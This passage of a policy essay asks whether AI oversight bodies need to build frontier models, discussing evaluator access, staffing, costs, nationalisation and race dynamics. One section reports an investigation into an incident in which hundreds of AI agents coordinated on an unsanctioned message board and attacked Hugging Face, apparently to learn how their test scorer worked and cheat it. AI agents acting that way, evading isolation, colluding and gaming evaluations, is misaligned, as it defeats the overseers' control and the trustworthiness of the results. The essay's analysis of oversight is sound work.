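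Other industries divide knowledge in the same way. ABC News compares AI testing with the work of the US road-safety agency, which makes no cars but runs them into walls, studies what happens to the dummies inside and sets national standards. The agency has a great advantage over the AI institutes because it can buy any car on sale, whereas nobody can buy a frontier model that its developer has not released.

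### An inquiry after an incident

Outsiders can also investigate after something has gone wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to work at OpenAI for a total of six days.

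They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents later joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer of their cybersecurity test worked. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible.

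On their first two visits, METR's investigators worked from about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR objected in a draft that this set was incomplete. OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied many more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check the coverage of the new set, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to an agent whose transcript it had. It concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. METR could do this ordinary auditing because it had a full record of the messages and had been invited to return.

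The terms of the visit limited the inquiry far more than the investigators' skills did. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or question the internal model most involved in the attack, though OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't question that model either. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the broad terms of the engagement. It let METR quote only thirty extracts of the agents' reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others.

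METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent, but a reader commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, required by law if necessary. That board builds no aircraft, so the reader accepts that an outsider can do the work and is asking for better terms.

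One difficulty METR faced is a reason for an overseer to have its own models. The transcripts were so long that METR had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI supplied for free and which was one of the models under investigation. The agents doing the reading made errors that METR missed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. METR noticed no outright lies but wasn't confident that it would have caught them. An overseer with a capable model of its own would not have to rely on a model it was investigating. But a rival company's model would work almost as well if OpenAI gave it access to the transcripts, and so might a good open-weight model running on OpenAI's premises.

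### What outsiders could not see

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that future investigators go further and examine whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would remove the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. The British institute faces a similar limit because its researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models.

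A public laboratory's engineers would know how they had trained their own model, but the methods and data of Anthropic and OpenAI would stay secret. The 1946 Authority would not have had this problem, because it would have owned all the lawful plants. An overseer of several competing developers needs permission or a legal right to read their records.

The same is true of unreleased models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites September 2026 reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. That month the institute said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but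 did not list them all. He admitted that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

His remark is a fair argument for having a national developer, but it concerns bargaining power and independence, while the knowledge premise is about competence. A British frontier model would give the institute something to study when the Americans denied it access to their models, and perhaps something to trade, but nobody in London would learn from it what Mythos 5.1 can do.

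Open-weight models avoid the problem, because anybody with enough computing power can test them. The American centre has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, without needing an American developer's goodwill. Even then, an evaluator gets only the finished model and has to guess at much of its training.

By May, the newer Mythos had completed both of the British institute's network simulations, so they could no longer be used to measure how much more capable the next model was. The institute is building harder ones with active defences. In April, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that low-budget evaluations can make a model look less capable than it is. Evaluators can narrow the gap between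 measured and actual capability with money and good test designers. Experience of training models would help them guess what is coming next, but they would still need to build the tests.

A smaller group of problems seems to call for experience in building AI. Someone who has run large training jobs knows which records a company keeps and can ask for them on the first day. METR's team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to understand how the company had put its datasets together. Judging a proposed fix is harder still. If a developer claims that changing the rewards in training will stop its agents from cheating, even an investigator with full access to the records has to judge how likely that is, and people who have tried such changes will do this better than people who have only read about them.

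This part of the knowledge premise holds up, but it is much weaker than the original. It shows that an overseer needs some people who have trained advanced models. It would show that the overseer must train them itself only if it could not hire such people, or if their knowledge became useless after a year or two away from the work. Nobody has measured how fast that knowledge goes out of date, but the worry is reasonable because the best methods change quickly and companies keep them secret.

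Experience building models does not ensure that a developer will notice or stop their misbehaviour, as OpenAI's case shows. Several of its researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before the attack. METR does not say when the company first noticed. Either its engineers missed this behaviour or they knew of it and failed to stop it.

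### Who takes the job

The talent premise is easier to test, because job advertisements give salaries. The figures below for public employers come from the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a notice for technical recruits, and from vacancies at The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. No leading AI developer is a public body. The Turing Institute does research and is not a frontier developer, but it is the closest public equivalent with published pay.

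| Employer | Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Technical staff | £65,000 to £145,000 in most offers |
| The Alan Turing Institute | A post concerned with language models | £96,000 to £115,000 |
| The Alan Turing Institute | Research associates, junior and senior | £45,505 to £58,482 |
| Leading AI companies | Offers that institute staff turned down | Several million dollars, according to The Star |

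At its top grade the institute pays £145,000 (about $195,000), made up of a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The post is outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital and data jobs. The government evidently can't hire these people on normal terms, and even with the allowance it pays them perhaps a tenth of what a company might.

Many people have joined the institute anyway, and the Star reports that a number of them walked away from multimillion-dollar packages. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads its red team, went there after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. To avoid a conflict of interest, the institute's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value. These are not the kind of recruits the 1946 consultants feared a police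 agency would get.

There is less evidence about who stays. Some staff describe their time at the institute as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. Leung has remained in public service, and in September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. The American centre, which also builds nothing, has lost two directors and other staff in a year, but it fired a director within days, which is a more obvious obstacle to recruitment than a lack of development work.

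As for what attracts people, the institute's advertisement is a useful guide, because an employer that can't compete on pay has to know what else it is selling. It offers:

- direct influence on how governments and companies handle frontier AI;
- access to several companies' models before release, with plenty of computing power;
- freedom to pursue research without pressure to ship a product;
- chances to publish and to work with outsiders.

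The institute can offer researchers access to several companies' models, which developers can't easily match, since an engineer at OpenAI doesn't normally get to examine Anthropic's next model. Some researchers may prefer that work to building models. If companies withdrew access, the institute would lose a reason for good people to join as well as its ability to examine the models.

The institute's staff design simulated networks and write software that automatically attacks chatbots, but they don't build frontier models. The institute is also recruiting engineers to develop ways of controlling and investigating future AI agents. One vacancy, the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, is for a team working on model transparency. The 1946 consultants offered a choice between policing and development, but much of this work falls between the two, and it seems to give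 technical people enough to do.

All this evidence comes from people who took the job at the institute. It leaves out researchers who will only work where they can train the largest models, and nobody knows how many there are or how much better an overseer would be with them. The claim that only development attracts experts is therefore false, but an overseer that doesn't develop AI may well fail to attract some experts, including a few of those most able to judge a developer's training methods.

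A public developer might not recruit these researchers either. If it paid £145,000, it would be offering a tenth of what companies pay engineers for the same work, without the institute's advantage of seeing everybody's models. If it matched the companies' pay, 100 researchers at $2 million each would cost about £150 million a year, excluding chips, which is more than twice the institute's annual budget.

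### Getting experience without leading the field

An overseer can acquire some of the missing knowledge more cheaply. The most direct way is to place evaluators inside the companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to accept. METR's visit was a short trial of this arrangement. In six days the investigators obtained unredacted transcripts and the researchers' own account of events, which they could hardly have got from outside. Evaluators who stayed for a year could watch a model change during training and learn which warnings the staff took seriously. This would close most of the gaps caused by lack of access, at least at the companies that took part, and give the overseer some second-hand experience.

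The value of embedding evaluators in a company depends on the terms. If the company decides which meetings they attend and what they may publish, they will know more than other outsiders but be unable to share it. METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions. Depending on companies for access is also a well-known way for overseers to become captured.

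Secondments supply more of the practical experience. An evaluator who spends a year on a company's training team makes some of the usual mistakes and learns how engineers find them. The institute's recruitment notice already allows people to join on secondment from other employers, bringing their experience with them. But each person knows one company's methods, may have to keep them confidential, and has knowledge that becomes steadily more outdated after leaving.

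Public computing power for safety research would mainly make testing more thorough. Evaluators could give models larger computing budgets and repeat each test fifty times instead of ten. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI during its six days of work, a sum that a public fund could easily cover. But METR also needed OpenAI to switch off safeguards that were blocking its analysis and to let it use the model at very high speed, and money alone would not have secured either.

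Training small models is the option closest to what the consultants had in mind. Staff could deliberately reward a small model for cheating and then ask colleagues who didn't know about the fault to find its cause. That would be good practice for the investigations METR wants, and it would cost far less than frontier development. But small models may never show the behaviour that matters most. A model that can barely finish a task by itself won't organise hundreds of copies into a joint project, so its trainers won't learn how such behaviour begins.

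A small public team could work much closer to the frontier by further training the best large open-weight models than by training its own from scratch. Staff could change one aspect of the training at a time and watch the effect. But they would be working on a model somebody else had started, without its full training history, and they would see new problems some months after the leading companies did. That delay may not matter much for judging whether a developer's explanation makes sense, but it matters for warning the government about a model that finishes training next week. To give that warning, the evaluators would need to be inside the company training the model.

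## Whether a public body can reach the frontier, and what a lead allows

A governance body can learn much of what it needs to oversee AI without training frontier models, but if it hopes to steer AI by staying ahead of its rivals, it has to reach the frontier first. It could build a new laboratory, pay a company to build a model for it, or take over an existing laboratory.

### Public and private budgets

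Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts the expected capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in 2026 at more than $700 billion, much of it for AI infrastructure, and contrasts this with national projects costing a few billion. CERN, the usual model for a shared public laboratory, costs its member states a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, about what the five companies are expected to spend in a day.

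The European Commission has compared its planned "gigafactories", very large data centres with public and private funding, to a CERN for AI. The Paris Peace Forum's *A blueprint for multinational advanced AI development* counts more than €20 billion of computing capacity in these and Europe's smaller AI factories. The US Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is instead meant to speed up research by connecting the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data. It uses companies' models, so even a very large budget would not make the department a leading developer.

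As far as anyone outside government knows, no public body has built a frontier model. The best-known public language model is Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Computing centres in countries including Switzerland, Austria, Norway and Australia pooled resources to make the model freely available (Taylor and Tan, 2025).

Training compute gives a rough measure of how far Apertus was from the frontier. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. Engineers usually estimate training compute by multiplying these two figures together and then by six, which gives about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. Belfield gives 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so Apertus used about a third as much compute as a model two and a half years older.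 Developers had since learned to get more from each calculation, so the gap in ability was probably smaller than the gap in compute, but the leading companies had moved well beyond GPT-4. The Swiss team cared more about openness and covering many languages than about reaching the frontier. Apertus is a fair example of what public bodies have tried to build so far, but they may be able to build much more.

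### Building from nothing

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading model, because it was worried about domestic cybersecurity. Allied countries lost access too. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) responded with a plan for "middle powers", well-off democracies other than the United States, to build their own frontier developer. He suggested starting with the European Union, Canada and Australia. He doubted that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees.

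Leicht, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, estimated the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, and data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Electricity, grid improvements and new power plants | $13 billion |
| Rented computing power and existing government supercomputers, to start work early | $25 billion |
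| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying roughly half of the middle powers' existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Use of foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep public support | $80 billion |

Leicht warns that he is no expert on chips or data centres and that his numbers could be off by a lot. Some are rough. For example, he allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year each, but four years at the higher rate would total only $4.8 billion. Correcting this would cut his overall estimate by about 1 per cent. The general scale is plausible, since Belfield, writing two years earlier, also expected frontier training to require hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment by 2030.

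The project would cost about $125 billion a year, roughly a sixth of what the five American companies are spending. Leicht considers a direct comparison misleading, because those companies need computing power to serve billions of users, while a new laboratory would have few customers at first.

The Paris Peace Forum is more hopeful. It argues that countries that work together can still afford the training costs, and that China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral came close to the frontier for much less. But €20 billion would pay for less than a tenth of the chips and data centres in Leicht's plan. Leicht argues that the low costs reported for Chinese models cover only the final training run and leave out earlier experiments, later training and the computing power that a laboratory's own AI agents use to write its code. The Forum also says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from,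 or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have moved to California and would need a reason to come back.

Leicht wants about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical staff. Most of the staff would have to come from existing frontier laboratories, partly because they would bring those laboratories' unpublished methods with them. He expects hiring to become a less useful way to acquire these methods as companies divide their secrets among employees and leave more of the work to AI agents.

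If everything went well, the project might deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch. Delay would be expensive. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), even a doubling of electricity prices would cost an American data centre less than opening a year late, so a government that spends a year looking for the cheapest site could easily lose more than it saves. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Leicht expects the project's total cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, two years of negotiation would add about $400 billion, bringing the total to $900 billion.

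The members could set up and fund a jointly owned company without unusual legal powers. But the chips come from Nvidia, an American company, and the US government could forbid their export. Leicht's answer is for the coalition to threaten to withhold things that American chip supply depends on, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. He calls this a highly risky bet, because the coalition would be using its best bargaining tool to protect a project that might fail anyway. A laboratory set up by the US government would not face an export ban, but it would have to compete with American companies for chips, power and people.

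Leicht's plan gives only limited support to the idea that a governance body should develop AI itself. He wants the laboratory run like a private company, with a separate layer of officials representing the member governments, because he fears that bureaucracy would slow the technical work. He also wants to secure access to AI for countries that might otherwise lose it, which is a separate issue from whether the laboratory would change how anyone else develops AI.

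He writes that "in the real world, none of this will happen", because the plan would require cautious governments to stake their finances on a technology they still see as speculative. For now he prefers deals in which middle powers supply parts, data centres and manufacturing in return for access to American models. Replying in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls the essay the best thing written on the subject but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing.

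Leicht also rejects the cheaper option of staying a few months behind the leaders. He argues that if the United States restricts access to the best models, second-best models will not protect anyone, and if it doesn't, countries can buy the best ones. His argument is too harsh on a laboratory meant only to train overseers, but such a laboratory would have no lead to use.

### Paying a company to build

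A leading company already has the chips, the staff and the methods, so a government that pays it could have a frontier model as soon as the next one is ready. The price depends on what the government wants. A special version of a model the company was already going to make might cost little more than the extra work. If the government wanted to keep the model from all other customers, it would have to compensate the company for the lost sales.

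Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* reports that the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to bring AI further into military work. One year of Leicht's project would cost more than 600 times as much as one of these contracts.

Belfield proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies that would spend money in stages. The partners would agree on a pilot project, run it, and increase their investment according to the results. Later they would absorb the remaining frontier projects and seek agreements with adversaries. The advantage over Leicht's plan is that governments could stop after the pilot without having lost hundreds of billions. However, Belfield expects that building such institutions could take years or decades, and a pilot too small to reach the frontier might reveal little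 about whether a bigger project would.

A company can also refuse. In early 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of military contracts, the US government threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president require companies to accept and prioritize government orders. Cassel reports in *Sam Altman wonders* that a *Fortune* editor described the threat as a kind of "soft nationalization".

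Governments are also looking for other kinds of leverage. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, lists shareholdings, subsidies, export controls and public computing power among the ways a state can gradually gain a claim on AI companies. He cites reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, and that India may take a small one in the developer Sarvam AI. The non-voting stakes he recommends would bring in money but give officials no say over training.

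Under all these arrangements, the government would receive a finished model without its staff learning how to train one, which was the point of the knowledge premise. The contractor would keep that experience and could use the same methods in its next model for everyone else. To become a real developer, the governance body would need its own people to direct the training, and it would then be close to running the laboratory itself.

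### Taking over an existing laboratory

Altman himself raised the idea of state development in March 2026. "It might be better if building AGI were a government project," he said, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, adding that he had long thought so but that it didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory. The journalist Casey Newton thought Altman did not want the government to take over the AI companies, at least not yet.

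Ackerman called for nationalisation in the online publication Zeteo on 30 October, and some readers thought he was proposing a bailout. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over.

The act would be a weak basis for this, because a power to put government orders first does not transfer ownership of the company that fills them. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Congress could pass a new law, but the Constitution also requires just compensation when the government takes private property. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* valued half the equity of the top seven AI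 companies at about $2.5 trillion, and predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would each be worth more than $1 trillion once they went public. Buying one of them at a fair price would therefore cost at least twice as much as Leicht's project, but the buyer would get a working frontier laboratory at once instead of a chance of having one in two years.

The bill the *Examiner* attacked would let the government acquire shares without paying for them. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI firms, payable in stock (Buntz, 2026, *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from his Senate office, Sanders asks who will own and control the future and who will benefit from it. Holding half the votes could give the government a real say in how a company trains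 its models. The *Examiner* calls the tax a euphemism for confiscation, so courts would probably have to decide whether compensation was due.

Another proposal is to wait until the companies are cheap. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) (2026), proposes that the government take over the two companies if they fail financially. The companies' research would move to national laboratories under Congress, and their data centres would become regulated utilities. A crash would solve most of the compensation problem, but investors would determine the timing. Schneier and Sanders also want to limit the resources spent on training and give up the pursuit of AGI. If rivals kept going, a laboratory run this way would soon fall behind the frontier.

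The usual objection to a takeover is that the staff would leave. Schneier and Sanders accept this. They would pay researchers on civil-service terms, and those who were dissatisfied could leave for private laboratories, if any could still afford to pay much more. Researchers would have fewer places to go after a general crash, or if the government took over every American laboratory at once. But if it took over only OpenAI, researchers who left could join Anthropic or Google the same week and take OpenAI's methods with them.

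The government could try to keep technical staff by matching private pay, though few legislatures would want to approve the expense. Leicht budgets about $40 billion over four years for 3,000 such staff, or more than $3 million a year each.

A state that seized a laboratory would at least keep its models. Leicht expects that most workers at a frontier developer in 2027 will be AI agents, which can't resign. But he expects people to still come up with the ideas, and he thinks researchers judge a project mainly by its leaders' taste in research. A laboratory that lost its best people could probably keep running its existing models for some time, but Schneier and Sanders note that frontier models lose their value within months, so the laboratory would soon need good ideas again.

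Writing for R Street, Thierer also argues that nationalisation would make it harder to stay at the frontier, because reviews, licences and central oversight would make bottom-up discovery much less likely. He points out that some of today's leading firms were unknown a few years ago. This is a stronger argument against taking over the whole industry than against a single public laboratory, which newcomers could still compete with. The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom Buntz quotes, expects that nobody abroad would trust a company partly owned by the US government. If he is right, a nationalised laboratory would lose foreign customers and need more money from the treasury.

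Leaving aside the political dangers of state control for now, the United States could therefore buy a frontier laboratory or take one by force, but it is much less certain that it could keep the laboratory at the frontier.

### What seven weeks can buy

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single index of what language models can do. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that no model since has led for nearly as long. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay in that period, at just over three months. The turnover shows little sign of slowing. In November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini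 4 Carbon on a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis.

Seven weeks is only a rough guide to how far ahead a developer is. A company that replaces its own top model with a better one keeps its lead, even though the first model's lead has ended. But a rival may have a stronger unreleased model, in which case the apparent leader has no lead.

Suppose a public laboratory is seven weeks ahead of its nearest rival and wants to do twelve weeks of extra safety work before releasing its model. Assume this work pauses all its other development and the rival does no extra safety work. If the laboratory does all twelve weeks, the rival catches up after seven and is five weeks ahead by the end. To finish level with the rival, the laboratory has to drop five weeks of the work. In both cases it uses up its lead, so it has to get seven weeks ahead again before it can pause for seven weeks on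 its next model without falling behind.

The final lead is the starting lead, minus the laboratory's extra safety work, plus any extra safety work by the rival:

7 − 12 + 0 = −5 weeks.

The laboratory could shorten the delay by hiring more testers or by doing some of the work while training the next model. If five of the twelve weeks caused no delay, the conflict would disappear. It would also disappear if a law made every developer do five weeks of extra safety work, because the laboratory could then do all its work and still be level with its rival (7 − 12 + 5 = 0). A regulator could enforce such a law without having its own laboratory.

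A whole country may have a much longer lead than any one developer. In April 2026 Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put the American lead over China at about seven months, and attributed it to around ten times as much computing power. Seven months is roughly 30 weeks, so if the US government controlled all the American laboratories, it could order 12 weeks of safety work and still be about 18 weeks ahead of China, provided the takeover itself hadn't slowed the laboratories down. This is the best argument for nationalising the whole industry instead of one company, because a government with a single laboratory would still have American rivals close behind.

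Transformer values the lead because it gives the government and companies time to strengthen their defences before dangerous abilities spread. They would need to use that time for security work, such as repairing weak software in hospitals and power companies. A public laboratory could help by finding the weaknesses, but the hospitals would still have to install the repairs.

### When another competitor makes everyone less safe

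A governance body that starts a laboratory also adds a competitor to the race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) analysed how competition affects safety, using a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. They assume that the first team to succeed will transform the world. That is a strong assumption, because the top place on Epoch's index has changed hands many times without ending the competition. The model therefore applies only to a future system that would end it.

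Each team has a capability, *c*, which reflects its talent and money. It chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. When enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

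Suppose everyone knows everyone else's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap *g*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just below *s* − *g*, which gives it an expected score of about *s* − *g*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Cutting corners pays when the first score is higher, which happens when *s* is greater than *g*/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at

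*s* = *g*/*e*,

or at 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity. Any higher, and the runner-up would overtake it.

With a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster. A third team with the same enmity might then join:

- If it is halfway between the other two, the leader's gap shrinks to 0.2. Its safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent.
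- If it is behind the runner-up, the leader's gap doesn't change and neither does the risk.
- If it is 0.6 ahead of the old leader, it becomes the new leader with a safety level of 0.75, and the risk falls to 25 per cent.

More competitors usually mean a smaller gap between the leader and the runner-up. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a given range, that gap averages a third of the range with two teams and a quarter with three. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the result as a race to the bottom, in which each firm that cuts its precautions encourages the others to do the same.

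A public laboratory is most likely to do harm if it becomes a close second or narrowly takes the lead. A body that spent Leicht's $500 billion and ended up a few weeks behind Anthropic would be a close second. A laboratory that stayed a year behind, like most public projects so far, would hardly affect the race, though it would have no lead to use for safety.

Defenders of a public laboratory might reply that it would care less about winning. Giving each team in the model its own level of enmity tests this. The leader's safety then depends on how much the runner-up minds losing. A public laboratory in second place would put no pressure on the leading company if it was content to see that company win safely and the company believed this. But if the public laboratory were in the lead, its good intentions would not help much, because it would still have to worry about a hostile rival close behind.

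Public bodies may not be relaxed about losing a race. A national laboratory founded to beat China would, by design, treat a Chinese win as a serious harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a future race could accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. A laboratory whose budget depended on staying near the frontier would have a similar reason to take risks.

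Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. In the example above, the runner-up knows exactly how much safety it has to give up to win. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. In the older model, each team sets its level of safety once, whereas in the newer one the firms choose how fast to advance as a safety threshold rises, and restraint is easier to keep up if each can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also found that a high enough risk of a shared disaster rules out racing, while a low risk lets it go on for ever.

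Another line of work considers the chance that teams that cut corners will be caught. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful teams pay for their precautions and advance more slowly than careless ones. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance in each round that a careless team will be found out and earn nothing that round, because nobody will adopt its products. Otherwise, teams share the market in proportion to their speed. If carelessness doubles a team's speed, it gets two-thirds of the market against a careful rival instead of half. A one-in-four chance of being found out would cancel that gain, if we ignore the cost of precautions and the prize for finishing first. A governance body could raise the chance of discovery through inspections, without entering the race.

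## Setting norms by being a developer

A laboratory that is only a few weeks ahead, or even slightly behind, can still steer AI if other developers copy its practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes this as the theory behind Anthropic, the company he heads. He calls it a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition pushes the others to adopt it. He thinks this works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for the rest. A governance body with its own laboratory could try the same approach without a monopoly or a long lead.

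### How a practice spreads

Rivals may simply copy a practice. Once someone publishes a safety technique, another laboratory can often use it with little more than its engineers' time.

Staff and customers may also come to expect it. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them. Even an exaggerated account, though, could lead a rival to change its behaviour.

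Lawmakers can also write a practice into law, which binds companies that would never have copied it. One company's example helps lawmakers do this, because its competitors can't easily claim that the practice is impossible.

It is much easier to show that a developer went first than that it caused others to follow. Two companies may adopt the same practice because the same minister asked both of them to. Good evidence of influence would include:

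- records or staff at a rival company naming the developer's example as the reason for a change;
- rivals copying details that no government or outside researcher had asked for;
- faster adoption by companies that compete with the developer for staff and customers than by companies that don't;
- rivals abandoning the practice after the developer does.

At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei described Anthropic and OpenAI as "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running an AI company. But the two companies recruit from the same pool, sell to many of the same customers and answer to the same governments, so comparing them can't show what OpenAI would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

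### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The best public example is the Human Genome Project, an international, mostly government-funded effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. Its US funders at first gave laboratories six months to release their data, according to NHGRI (2003), the US government's genome research institute. In February 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed on a far stricter rule. By early 1998 formal policies required laboratories to release new sequences every day, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history of these rules.

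Scientists normally keep data to themselves until they have published, so releasing sequence data daily was a large change. It spread through pressure as well as example. The funders of more than 90 per cent of the early sequencing supported daily release. When Germany and Japan did not formally adopt it, US project leaders sent letters indicating that laboratories that did not comply would be shut out of the consortium. Nobody could monitor compliance closely, but the rule held. Much of the pressure therefore came from control over money and membership, which a funder can have without sequencing anything itself.

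In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter and a maker of laboratory instruments announced a private competitor, soon named Celera. It planned to sequence the genome within three years and sell access to the results. The public project moved up its deadlines in response. The two sides announced rough drafts together in June 2000 and published them in February 2001.

Celera never adopted daily release. It let academics look at its data but restricted what they could pass on, and it charged companies. Once the public project had sequenced the same gene, anyone could use the public version for free, so Celera's control over any gene lasted two years at most.

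Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this episode to measure how much the restrictions had hindered later research and product development. She compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were in the public domain from the start. For each gene, she looked at later research on its links to human traits and diseases, and at whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test based on it.

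A simple comparison could mislead, because the public laboratories might have started with the most promising genes and left the less promising ones to Celera. Williams therefore also followed individual genes over time to see whether work on them increased when the restrictions ended, which controls for fixed differences between genes.

She found that Celera's intellectual property reduced later research on the genes it covered, and the development of products such as diagnostic tests, by about 20 to 30 per cent. The loss persisted after the restrictions ended.

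This is strong evidence that open release helped later research, but it isn't evidence that Celera was harmful overall. Williams compared the genes Celera sequenced with an imaginary case in which the same genes had always been public. Without Celera, the public project might have sequenced some of them later.

The study also doesn't show a public developer changing a rival's conduct. The Human Genome Project shaped the outcome because it was a credible competitor and gave its output away. If it had been ten years behind, Celera's customers would have had to keep paying. If it had charged for its data, researchers would only have exchanged one set of restrictions for another.

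A public AI laboratory could use the same method to share tests for dangerous capabilities or tools for monitoring AI agents, so that no company could say they were too expensive to develop. But the method doesn't work for restraint. Celera's version of a gene lost its value when the public project released that gene, whereas a rival's dangerous model becomes more valuable if a public laboratory holds its own back, because customers who want one can't get it from the public laboratory. Giving away a frontier model would undercut the companies, but it would also spread the capabilities that the governance body was supposed to limit.

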